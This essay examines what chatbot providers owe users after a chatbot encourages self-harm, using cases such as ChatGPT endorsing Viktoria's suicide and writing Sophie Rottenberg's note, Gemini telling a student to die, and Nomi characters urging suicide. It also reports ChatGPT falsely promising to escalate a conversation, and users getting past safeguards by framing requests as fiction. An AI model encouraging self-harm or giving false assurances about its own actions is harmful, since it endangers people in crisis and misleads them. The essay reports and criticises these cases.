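# What AI Providers Owe Users After a Chatbot Encourages Self-Harm

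## What happens when a chatbot encourages self-harm, and what could be owed afterwards

Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which have learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Companies offer most chatbots as general assistants, but people also talk to them about their troubles. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, in which three in ten American adults said they use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

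Chatbots occasionally answer a suicidal person with a harmful output, meaning a message that encourages, endorses or assists suicide or self-injury. The company that makes the chatbot available to the public is its provider. Repair is everything the provider does for the affected person afterwards, as distinct from preventing the next harmful output. Providers publish a good deal about prevention. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explain at length how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models to reply more safely. Neither mentions anything the company does for a person who has already received a harmful output.

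### Distress, harmful output, harm

A user expressing distress, a chatbot producing a harmful output, and the user coming to harm are separate events that can each happen without the others, though public discussion tends to run them together. A user can write about suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from passive wishes to be dead to a definite plan) and get a sensible reply with a helpline number. Some people who come to harm never told anyone they were in danger. Techdirt's essay *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the week or month before their death.

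Harmful chatbot output does not always lead to a death. The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* reports that Viktoria, a young Ukrainian woman in Poland, received messages from ChatGPT that endorsed her suicide. She did not act on them and is now getting medical help.

If a provider owes a user repair, it owes it as soon as the chatbot produces the harmful output. Waiting for an injury would make little sense, because repair can most help someone who has read the message but is still unhurt.

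If a chatbot tells a user that ending their life is a reasonable choice, the provider might owe that person five things. Detection would mean finding the exchange without waiting for the user or a relative to complain. Acknowledgement and apology would mean telling the user plainly that the message was wrong and that the company is sorry. Crisis help would mean putting the user in touch with someone trained to help, at least through a crisis referral, which is a message that directs a person to a helpline, text line or emergency service. Follow-up would mean contacting the user days or weeks later to ask how they are and offer help again. Disclosure would mean explaining to the user, or to the family if the user has died, what the chatbot wrote, why the safeguards failed and what the company has changed.

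Some of this exists already, but companies have mostly built it around the user's distress. At first, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Anthropic now runs a classifier on Claude.ai, the app for its chatbot Claude. The classifier is a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen and brings up a banner with crisis services. The company lists possible suicidal ideation and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm as triggers, but not bad replies from Claude.

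A crisis referral also doesn't guarantee that anyone reaches help. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American suicide and crisis line, to Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. NPR could not establish whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Some people dislike the referral itself. One commenter on the Techdirt essay, who described chronic depression and a past attempt, called hotline prompts "incredibly counterproductive" because they shut down talk. This is a single comment, but it suggests that attempts at repair can also hurt people.

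### Who the provider is

Often one company builds the model and another runs the app. A start-up may rent a model and add its own name, personality and instructions. Its software sends users' messages to the model and receives the replies through an application programming interface. The start-up is then the provider. It holds the account and the conversation, and it is usually the only party able to write to the user.

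Anthropic's suicide and self-harm protocol takes a similar approach in practice. It describes automated detection in the company's own consumer app but no equivalent for apps that other firms build on Claude. What users see can also differ between the two settings, because an app adds its own instructions, classifiers and banners to the bare model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two settings separately and compared the responses.

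The model's builder still has a role because it can retrain the model, which the start-up often cannot do. If a start-up finds a harmful output and doesn't tell the builder, the same fault may remain in every other app that uses the model.

### How many people this could concern

The most quoted figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so this comes to 1.2 million people, the number the BBC reported. In August 2026 NPR gave a figure of more than 1.35 million, which is higher because it applied the same 0.15% to a larger audience of 900 million users. OpenAI's May 2026 statement has no new rate, so it is unknown whether the share of users in danger has risen or fallen since 2025.

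These figures all count users' messages and leave out ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said only that replies falling short of its desired behaviour in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less frequent. It gave no starting rate, so the remaining rate could be 35 in a thousand, if it began at one in ten, or 35 in a million, if it began at one in ten thousand. The category is presumably also wider than harmful output, since a reply could fall short just by leaving out a helpline. Clinicians who rated the same replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

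OpenAI's suicide and self-harm test cannot be used to estimate how many of the million-odd conversations a week go wrong. OpenAI chose test conversations that the model was likely to handle badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) put the weekly figure beside the 91% that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored on the test. A reader could easily draw the unsupported conclusion that the remaining 9% of those weekly conversations went wrong.

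Signs of suicidal planning are also hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the users who show them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of a million users show such signs, the detector finds 1,485 of those 1,500 people. It also wrongly flags 9,985 others, so about seven in eight flags are false positives. These numbers are invented apart from the 0.15%, but OpenAI describes the same trade-off and accepts some false positives in order to find enough real cases.

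The closest thing to a count of harmful outputs comes from users' own reports. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported this more often than older ones. These figures depend on what teenagers remember and on what they took "encouraged" to mean, and chat logs would be needed to establish how often the messages meet the definition. But even if most of the teenagers who reported encouragement were mistaken, the remaining cases would be too many for a provider to treat as freak events.

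### Harm from the help itself

In medicine, iatrogenic harm is harm caused by the care or help itself rather than by the original condition, such as an infection that a patient picks up from surgery. Talking treatments can cause it too. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, a review of trials funded by a British research body, defines harm as "a sustained deterioration that is caused directly by the psychological intervention". The word "sustained" excludes passing discomfort, which is often a necessary part of psychological change. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* reports that in large studies between 3% and 10% of psychotherapy clients get worse during treatment, though not all of them because of it.

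Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, applies the term to chatbots. In *Warning* (2025), an article for the British Journal of Psychiatry, Frances praises chatbots as therapists for people with everyday problems or milder disorders. Frances argues that they are both pleasant and dangerous because companies design them to validate what users think and feel, and validation is the wrong response to a person who believes that they ought to die. Frances admits that these opinions rest mostly on intuition and experience. Frances and Ramos also compiled the *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) for Psychiatric Times. The report gathers cases from databases and the press under the heading "Iatrogenic Harms" and describes its evidence as "necessarily anecdotal". The cases range from suicide and psychosis to scams against the elderly, but calling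 scams iatrogenic makes the term far too broad, since the scammer was never trying to help the victim.

The word "iatrogenic" fits suicide and self-injury better, though still awkwardly. Unlike a doctor, the provider of a general chatbot has not accepted the person as a patient and does not answer to a profession. Anthropic, for one, states that Claude is not a substitute for mental health care. A later commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that chatbots practise psychiatry "without a license" and without medical morals. Calling the harm iatrogenic therefore does not settle what a provider owes, but it does capture what is peculiar about the injury, that the person went looking for help and the help made things worse.

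### What a transcript can show about cause

Suicide has many causes, and a transcript rarely shows what would have happened without the chatbot. The review of British trials argues that when a depressed patient dies by suicide during treatment, it would be wrong to assume that the treatment was responsible. In an individual case, the review adds, it is probably impossible to separate harm done by treatment from the natural course of the illness or from events in the patient's life. A randomised trial can separate them by comparing a treated group with an untreated one, but no ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal people to receive harmful chatbot outputs.

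The remaining evidence is weaker. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had done damage, but it does not claim to estimate how common such harm is or what causal role the chatbot played. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found press reports of at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which the family or clinicians thought a chatbot had contributed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, many of them conceptual discussions, correlational studies or tests on invented cases. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, users drift towards a crisis over days or weeks and seldom reach it at a single tipping point, so one terrible message may explain less than the hundreds of messages around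 it.

Techdirt argues from this kind of uncertainty that lawyers and pundits should not claim to know that a chatbot caused a death, since even psychiatrists with decades of practice lose patients who gave no warning. This is right about particular deaths. It proves less about encouragement in general, because we can know that something makes death more likely without being able to predict who will die, and Techdirt accepts that a chatbot can make matters worse for someone already in crisis. There is also direct testimony about smaller effects. Viktoria told the BBC that she felt worse as soon as she read the messages, and that they brought her closer to suicide. One person's memory is limited evidence, but she is the best available witness to changes in her own state of mind.

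*Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, the plan for a systematic review, classes any unwanted event as severe if it calls for high-intensity treatment, and says clinicians should address severe events "irrespective of causality". The same reasoning fits most of the five duties. A provider can check on a user, apologise for a message and explain how it came about without first proving what the message did. The reasoning doesn't extend to compensation for a death, where much of the dispute is about the cause.

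### Why the maker of a danger owes more than a bystander

A walker who finds a stranger on the path with a twisted ankle owes them some help, perhaps a phone call and a few minutes' company. If the walker's own dog knocked the stranger over, most people would expect much more. The walker should stay until help arrives, say what happened, apologise, and ring the next day, even if others nearby could do these things just as well. If the dog had always been gentle, that reduces the duty only slightly, because the extra duty comes from causing the danger, and fault merely adds to it. The duty isn't much reduced if the stranger was already limping, either.

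The provider of a chatbot is in the same position as the dog's owner. It chose the model, shaped how the chatbot talks and released it to the public, so a harmful output is a danger from its own product, even when the user was suicidal before the conversation. A bystander might meet their duty by giving a helpline number, but someone who has made the danger worse also owes the acknowledgement and the follow-up. The law imposes narrower duties towards people one has endangered, but the moral argument does not depend on them.

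A provider's best defence is that the user was responsible. Another commenter on the Techdirt essay wrote that, in the cases they had seen, users got around the protections, for instance by claiming the conversation was only for a story. On this view, a provider has nothing to apologise for when a user works hard to defeat a safeguard and is harmed as a result.

That argument substantially weakens the case for blaming the provider, and it may reduce what the provider should pay. It succeeds completely where nobody was in danger, as when a researcher or novelist coaxes a grim reply out of a chatbot. It is much weaker when the user is in crisis. The fence-climber chose the risk with a clear head, whereas psychiatrists quoted by Techdirt describe the last stage before suicide as a state in which distress overwhelms the thinking part of the brain. Providers also know that users disguise these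 requests. Anthropic's classifier looks for fiction about suicide, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret an innocent-looking request in light of earlier signs of distress. Because these companies expect such disguises, they can hardly claim that using one ends their responsibility.

Both the user and the chatbot can steer a conversation toward self-harm. Anthropic notes that a model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, which makes a conversation that has gone wrong harder to turn around. After some hours, it may be impossible to tell who led whom. Even if the user deliberately got past the chatbot's safeguards, a provider that learns the user has been hurt should try to get them help before disputing who was at fault.

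## A survivor's family complains to OpenAI: the case of Viktoria

Viktoria's case is one of the few public accounts of what a provider told a living user's family after they complained about a harmful output. The BBC published it in November 2025 after obtaining transcripts of the conversations and speaking to Viktoria and her mother, Svitlana.

### From the first messages to the complaint

Viktoria was 17 when she and her mother moved to Poland after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. She missed her friends and was once so homesick that she built a scale model of the family's old flat. By the summer of 2025 she was talking to ChatGPT in Russian for up to six hours a day and enjoyed its informal tone. Her mental health got worse. She spent time in hospital, lost her job, and was discharged without access to a psychiatrist. In July, aged 20, she began discussing suicide with the chatbot.

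ChatGPT said in one reply that it must not describe methods of suicide, but in others it assessed her plan, and it drafted a suicide note after she had said she did not want to write one. It told her that she had a "brain malfunction", that her death would be forgotten, and that it would be with her "till the end, without judging" if she chose death. It gave her no emergency number and did not suggest that she see a professional or talk to her mother. It also criticised the way her mother would grieve. Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the transcripts appeared to show ChatGPT encouraging an exclusive relationship that pushed family aside, although family support helps to protect young people from self-harm.

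Viktoria then showed the messages to her mother and afterwards agreed to see a psychiatrist. She says her health has improved, and she is grateful to her Polish friends for their support. The messages had made her feel worse, but showing them to her mother helped get her into treatment. If OpenAI had written to tell her that the replies were wrong and suggested that she show them to someone she trusted, she might have got treatment sooner.

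The family complained to OpenAI in July. The support team told Svitlana that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable" and a "violation" of the company's safety standards. It promised an "urgent safety review" of the conversation and said this might take several days or weeks. Four months later the family had heard no findings. OpenAI did not answer when the BBC asked what the investigation had shown. In a statement, the company described "heartbreaking messages from someone turning to an earlier version of ChatGPT" and said that in October it had improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress and expanded referrals to professional help. As far as public reports show, the family had still received no findings by December 2026.

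### The reply measured against the five duties

OpenAI came closer to meeting the duty of acknowledgement than any of the other four. Its support team said plainly that what happened was "absolutely unacceptable" and, by calling it a violation, conceded that the product had broken the company's own rules. However, the BBC quotes no apology and reports no message to Viktoria herself. The later press statement is weaker because it calls what Viktoria wrote "heartbreaking" but doesn't describe ChatGPT's replies. Its mention of an earlier version may well be accurate, but it was little use to a family asking about July.

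OpenAI did not make the disclosure it had promised. Privacy could explain why it held some information back, because Viktoria was an adult and a company should not send her conversations to her mother without permission. But the family already had the conversations, and Viktoria could have given permission in a single email. Most of what a review would find also concerns the company's safeguards, which are not her private information.

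The other three duties never came up in the correspondence that the BBC describes. OpenAI seems to have learned of the conversation from the complaint, so there is no sign that detection worked. Nobody appears to have offered crisis help. Viktoria may already have agreed to see a psychiatrist by then, so a helpline number might have added little, but the support team could not assume that. It could have asked whether she was safe and whether anyone was treating her. Follow-up would have been easy, since the review gave the company a reason to write again. Even a short letter in August, admitting that the review was unfinished and asking how Viktoria was, would have met that duty. Promising a review and then going quiet may be worse than promising nothing, because the family waits for an answer it might have looked for elsewhere.

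### What the review could have told them

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it had already trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help. In July ChatGPT had not done this for Viktoria, and a usable result would begin by explaining why. It could have covered:

- whether the company's records match the family's transcript, and which model wrote the replies;
- which replies broke which rules, given that the support team had already found a violation;
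- whether any automated system flagged the conversation at the time, and what happened to the flag;
- the likeliest reason that no crisis referral appeared, for example that the conversation was in Russian or had gone on for a very long time, and how confident the company is of that;
- what the company has changed, and how the current model replies when staff give it the same messages;
- what information about Viktoria the chatbot still holds, and how she can delete it.

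The first three mostly require looking things up. The fourth is harder because engineers often cannot say why a language model produced a particular sentence, and the answer might be that nobody knows. That would still be a finding, and telling the family would at least let them stop waiting.

A company has two legitimate reasons to say less. Details of how a safeguard failed might help other people get around it, although the company could fix the fault before explaining it. More seriously, written findings could become evidence in a lawsuit. Hospitals face the same risk, yet some still tell patients what an internal investigation found. In this case, OpenAI had already conceded part of its legal position when its support team used the word "violation" in a reply to the user's mother.

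### What other people heard after reporting a problem

One neglected complaint proves little about a company with hundreds of millions of users. Much of the wider evidence comes from people who are suing OpenAI. The exception is a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and collected 20 harmful ChatGPT replies about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. On 17 September 2025 they reported each one through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. In two weeks they received one answer, which came after seven days. It did not identify the report it was answering, address what ChatGPT had written, or offer a way to take the matter further.

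The test has weaknesses. Staff may have treated 20 reports from one account as a single matter, and the researchers got some of the replies by claiming to need them for a presentation. But even if the one answer covered all 20 reports, it took a week to reach someone who appeared to be a child reporting material about suicide. A human reader should have treated such a report as urgent.

A lawsuit filed in April 2026 concerns stalking and involves self-harm only indirectly, but it quotes correspondence very like Svitlana's. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that in November 2025 an anonymous woman reported to OpenAI that a former partner was using ChatGPT to harass her. In an email signed with only a first name, OpenAI's support team allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it was carefully reviewing the information, but never wrote to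 her again.

The same complaint quotes OpenAI's emails to the man, a subscriber whose account the company had banned in August 2025. He appealed, and allegedly received a decision the same day and a second email the next day reversing it and apologising for the inconvenience. Reviewing a ban is simpler than reviewing a chatbot's behaviour over weeks of conversation, so the two are not strictly comparable. If the emails are genuine, however, OpenAI already has staff who can review an account and tell the user their decision within a day.

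Some users complain to the chatbot they have been confiding in. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, came to believe in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had made a great mathematical discovery. When he realised that they had not, he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Fortune (2025) reports the same wording from an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot file such reports. Brooks later wrote to the support team and got several automated messages.

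Brooks was not suicidal, but a suicidal user could receive the same false assurance and reasonably conclude that someone at the company was about to intervene. A chatbot that cannot report an incident should be able to say so and give the address of a person who can deal with it.

### Google's answer to the Gemini message

In November 2024 Google had to account for a harmful output that reached a user who was not in crisis. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties ageing adults face. With his sister Sumedha sitting next to him, he received a message describing him as a burden on society and ending with a request that he die. Reddy told CBS News Detroit that his heart was racing, and he called for accountability.

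Google said in a statement, printed in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It conceded that the message broke its policies and said it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring". Sumedha Reddy objected that the message could have put someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge".

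She had a point about Google's description of the message as nonsense. The message was grammatical, it addressed the reader directly, and its request was unmistakable. Google presumably meant that it had nothing to do with the homework, which is true, but calling it nonsense treats the event as a glitch in the text and ignores how the message would affect someone who already felt like a burden.

Google at least said it had acted, whereas OpenAI told Svitlana only that it was going to investigate. Neither company gave enough detail for outsiders to check. Reddy had his sister with him and had not been thinking of suicide, so he had little need of crisis help or later contact. Google's more pressing duty was to find out whether other users had received similar messages. If Gemini could produce one during a homework session, it might have sent others, including to people in much worse shape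 than Reddy. Google did not say in its statement whether it had looked for them.

### Sophie Rottenberg's parents

The parents of Sophie Rottenberg have a different kind of complaint. They learned of her conversations with ChatGPT only months after her death, when her best friend asked to see her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry. When she wrote about suicidal thoughts, it urged her to seek professional support and gave her the 988 number. NPR, which has read the log, reports no message that encouraged her to die.

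ChatGPT twice refused to write Rottenberg's suicide note, but on her third request it wrote the note that she left for her parents. Writing it was assistance, and so a harmful output, even though the conversation mostly pointed her towards care. An apology for the note would be as straightforward as an apology to Viktoria.

Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, is at least as troubled that nobody else knew. Rottenberg's therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. Reiley told NPR that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would probably have come out with her friend, her therapist or her parents, and that she might be alive. Reiley also told WKBW, a Buffalo television station, that nobody can know whether Rottenberg would otherwise have confided in a person. That uncertainty makes it hard to say what OpenAI should apologise for. Telling a relative would have meant breaking an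 adult's confidence, and people disagree about when a chatbot should do that.

The parents' claim to an explanation is stronger. They could reasonably ask whether any automated system flagged the conversation, whether an employee ever saw it, and why ChatGPT complied with a request it had already refused twice. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR in 2026 that this was "a heartbreaking situation" and described ChatGPT's current safeguards. NPR does not say whether the company has ever contacted the parents.

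They chose not to sue. Reiley, a journalist, tells the family's story publicly and campaigns for regulation. A lawsuit is the main way a family can force a company to hand over its records, so parents who don't sue will learn only what the company volunteers. Most people would find it odd if a company owed a family an explanation only when the family sued, particularly since the company has good reason to prefer that families don't.

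### Survivors who have sued

Several people who survived a crisis involving ChatGPT sued OpenAI in 2026. Their court papers focus on how the company designed ChatGPT and give only patchy information about what it did for the plaintiffs before they sued. In October, Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The announcement does not mention whether either had complained to OpenAI.

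Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and, on the day of the attempt, assured him that other people would carry on unaffected without him. During his recovery he asked ChatGPT to help him understand what had happened. It allegedly told him that he had survived "because I did not let you go". The lawsuit's account of his illness and recovery mentions no contact with anyone at OpenAI. If there was none, the only explanation he received was one the chatbot had made up. OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring a complaint that nobody sent, so any repair for someone like Lines would have to start with the company finding the conversation on its own.

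Paul Hebert, who has worked in technology for 30 years, sued OpenAI without a lawyer in May 2026 over what he calls an "iatrogenic spiral" between March and August 2025. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he alleges that he sent OpenAI four written notifications about suicide between June and August 2025 and got no response to any of them. He also asked for a copy of the data the company held on him. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged that request within 43 seconds, then declined to fulfil it for more than four months. Hebert says he also contacted the board of directors and nobody replied.

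Hebert had given a similar account before he sued. In AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025), the press release for a support group he founded, he said he had asked OpenAI for help and "was met with silence". He was promoting a book at the time. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the suit when Tech Observer reported it. A court may never settle whether ChatGPT caused his crisis, but it is much easier to establish whether anyone answered his four messages, because OpenAI should still have the emails.

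## Companion apps that receive reports: Nomi and the Australian inquiry

A companion chatbot is designed for, or at least capable of, a continuing personal relationship with its user. On Nomi, an app from a small company, Glimpse AI, people create a character, decide whether it will be a friend, mentor or romantic partner, and talk to it for an average of 41 minutes a day. Hebert says OpenAI ignored him four times, but when a Nomi user reported a harmful output in early 2025, Glimpse AI replied and defended the chatbot.

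### What Al Nowatzki reported

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old from Minnesota, makes a podcast from his conversations with chatbots, in which he pushes them into absurd situations to see where they go wrong. He was not at risk of suicide. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) describes one such conversation, based on screenshots Nowatzki supplied. He had been talking for five months to Erin, a chatbot girlfriend on Nomi, and had invented a plot in which another woman killed her. In late January he told Erin, now speaking from the afterlife, that he wanted to be where she was. The chatbot agreed that he should join her, gave him instructions for killing himself, and urged him on when he pretended to lose his nerve.

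Harrison Dupré, in *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself*, remarks that Nowatzki seems to have brought the violence into the story himself. Nowatzki wondered about this too, and in early February he tried again with a new character, Crystal, using the default settings. He says Crystal recommended suicide methods after six prompts. Two conversations with one determined tester can't show how often this happens to ordinary users, but the strange plot was evidently not needed to get such a response. Other users had described similar messages on Nomi's Discord, a public chat forum, since at least 2023. One wrote that a character had proposed a suicide pact and then backed down when questioned.

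After the conversation with Erin, Nowatzki posted his screenshots on the Discord. A volunteer moderator took them down because of the subject and suggested that he open a support ticket. In the ticket he asked for a "hard stop" whenever suicide came up, or at least a message with the 988 number. A support specialist replied that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", and added that the company cared about suicide awareness. Nowatzki wrote back that chatbots have no thoughts to censor. He got no answer and was then blocked from the Discord chat for a week without explanation.

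Taking down the screenshots was sensible because they contained instructions, but it also removed the warning from the one place where other users might have seen it, so the company needed to act on the ticket. Guo asked what the company had done about this report and the older ones and got no direct answer. A representative said the company welcomed "white hat" reports, those from well-meaning testers, and blamed "malicious users" for getting around the chatbot's "natural prosocial instincts". Nowatzki needed no crisis help, but Guo's account doesn't mention anyone at the company asking whether he was safe.

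### The case for an uncensored chatbot

The word "censorship" makes the reply sound worse than the thinking behind it. Alex Cardinell, who runs Glimpse AI, explained that thinking better in an interview for TechCrunch's *Nomi’s companion chatbots will now remember things like the colleague*. Cardinell said some people probably download Nomi at one of the lowest points of their lives, and "the last thing I want to do is then reject those users". Cardinell argued that people who feel heard open up and may then reconsider, and described talking to users who saw a therapist because their Nomi had encouraged it.

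This argument is serious because a filter that reacts to the word "suicide" will also cut off a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide, and someone who admits to suicidal thoughts for the first time and gets a canned refusal may not try again. Abrupt changes to a companion can also hurt people. When Replika, another companion app, stopped supporting erotic role play, users who had formed erotic relationships with their companions felt rejected, and TechCrunch says product changes of this kind have sent people into crisis. A hurried safety fix could therefore harm the users it is meant to protect.

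Nowatzki's complaint, however, was about encouragement. A chatbot can listen to a suicidal person without agreeing with them, so Glimpse AI could have stopped its chatbots from encouraging suicide and still let users talk about anything. The argument also applies to only one of his two requests, since a hard stop would end the conversation but a helpline number next to the reply would not. Replika offers both conversation and a helpline. According to 404 Media, it sends a hotline link to users who seem suicidal, and a study that the company has promoted credits it with halting suicidal thoughts in some of them.

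Cardinell defended Nomi again in August 2025, in a statement quoted in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025). He said that a core update had addressed many of the problems an Australian researcher had found, and that multiple users said Nomi had "saved their lives". Some users probably did say so, and they may be right. But their accounts are poor evidence of how often the chatbot does harm, because people a companion has helped are much more likely to write to its maker than people it has harmed, and those who died cannot write at all.

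### Messages that the user did not ask for

For Crystal, Nowatzki had turned on a feature that lets a character message the user first. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, the Australian online safety regulator's guide to the app, explains that a character with this setting may "carry out an activity" while the user is away and then message them about it. When Nowatzki opened the app the next day, he found two new messages. One supported his supposed decision and told him to go through with it. The other, sent later the same day, told him not to doubt himself. Glimpse AI did not respond when Guo asked about the messages.

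Unlike a harmful reply, which arrives during a conversation, an unprompted message can reach someone who has closed the app, perhaps because they were feeling better, and bring up suicide again. Nowatzki had also sent his ticket about Erin before Crystal wrote to him, so the company already had his report about suicide when its product urged him to die. A cautious provider would switch off unprompted messages for anyone who sends such a report, which requires only one change to that user's account.

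The same feature makes repair easier. Companies sometimes have no good way of reaching a user, but an app that can send unprompted messages about a character's day can also send one saying that an earlier reply was wrong, that the company is sorry, and where to find help. The company can send this in the same chat, where the person will probably look, and can identify the reply it is correcting.

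The correction should come from the company under its own name. An apology in Crystal's voice would keep up the fiction that Crystal had changed her mind, and the user might wonder whether she would change it back. Few users would object to a company correcting its own dangerous advice, even if those who switched on the feature consented only to messages from a character. The company can usually reach those who left the feature off through the email address on their account.

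Companies have some reason to limit such messages. Meta has tested chatbots that send unprompted messages, and Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* reports that they do so only after the user has started a conversation, and stop if the user ignores a message. That is a good rule for small talk, but after a harmful output, silence may mean the user is annoyed or in danger, so the company would have to decide whether to try once more by email.

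### What four companies told the regulator

On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to the makers of Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for not complying. The questions were mainly about protecting children. In March 2026, eSafety published the answers as *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. They cover July to September 2025, and the figures are global.

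| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked users' prompts for self-harm | On all models | On a third of its models | On half of its models | No |
| Directed users to help | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | No figure |

These are the companies' own answers, which eSafety did not test. Even the "yes" for Character.AI warrants caution, because a journalist for Crisis Now needed several clicks to reach the app's mental health resources from a chat. In November 2026 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that companies' policies and assurances are not enough to show whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

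The shares of models are also hard to interpret, because an app may use one model for nearly all its conversations and others for pictures or voices. The half of its models that Nomi did not check included the one it had built itself. Chai checked prompts on a third of its models and checked nothing on 22%; the rest ran on an outside partner's computers or were of a kind that eSafety did not expect it to check. Chai had long known of the danger. Fraser, a law lecturer in Queensland, recalls that after a Belgian man who had been talking to a Chai character died by suicide, the company said it was "working our hardest to minimise harm".

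Chai told eSafety that when a user expressed an intention to self-harm, a different model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety nevertheless lists Chai among the apps that did not direct users to help. Perhaps the resources were general advice with no helpline, but eSafety doesn't explain the difference. Its findings also contain contradictory figures for the share of models that Nomi left out when checking its characters' replies for self-harm, 17% in one passage and 83% in another.

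Most of these measures respond to what the user writes. Character.AI showed adults a route to help if their message matched a list of terms, so an adult who used none of those terms could receive a harmful output without being offered help. For users under 18, it also ran a classifier over the chatbot's messages and offered help when it found a problem. This is the closest measure to repair in the findings, because the chatbot's words alone can trigger it.

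Character.AI did nearly the reverse. When its filter caught a chatbot's message, a pop-up warned the user to comply with the terms of service. Some users were probably trying to provoke the message, but the others were reprimanded for something the chatbot wrote.

### What happens to a report

eSafety did not publish how long companies took to respond to user reports. Character.AI and Chai said that when users reported images of self-harm, they removed the images and banned the account responsible. eSafety does not describe either company replying to the person who made the report.

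Chai has since upgraded its reporting tools. By December 2026, its *Safety Center* told users that they could report any character or message inside the app, that the character's creator would not learn who had reported it, and that they could go to eSafety if the company failed to resolve a serious problem. It set no deadline for a reply. Promising anonymity makes sense if the character's creator might retaliate, but someone who has just read a message telling them to die needs the company to know who they are.

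A small staff is a weak excuse for not answering reports. Character.AI had 642 confirmed reports about self-harm, or seven a day, and 16 of its 37 staff were moderators. The moderators had other work, including several times as many reports about pornography and child abuse, but one person could write seven careful replies a day. Chai had 6.5 staff and 28 reports in three months. None of Nomi's seven employees was assigned to safety, but it had only two reports and could have phoned both people if they had left a number.

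### What the report counts can show

The counts show that companies do learn of self-harm incidents from users, and that staff who looked at these 672 reports agreed that something had broken the rules. The counts do not show which app is safest. Character.AI had 642 reports and Nomi had two, but that enormous difference disappears after adjusting for downloads. Guo gives 120,000 downloads for Nomi and 51 million for Character.AI in early 2025, or one report for every 60,000 downloads of Nomi and one for every 79,000 of Character.AI. Downloads are a crude measure of use, and two reports are too few to support a ranking.

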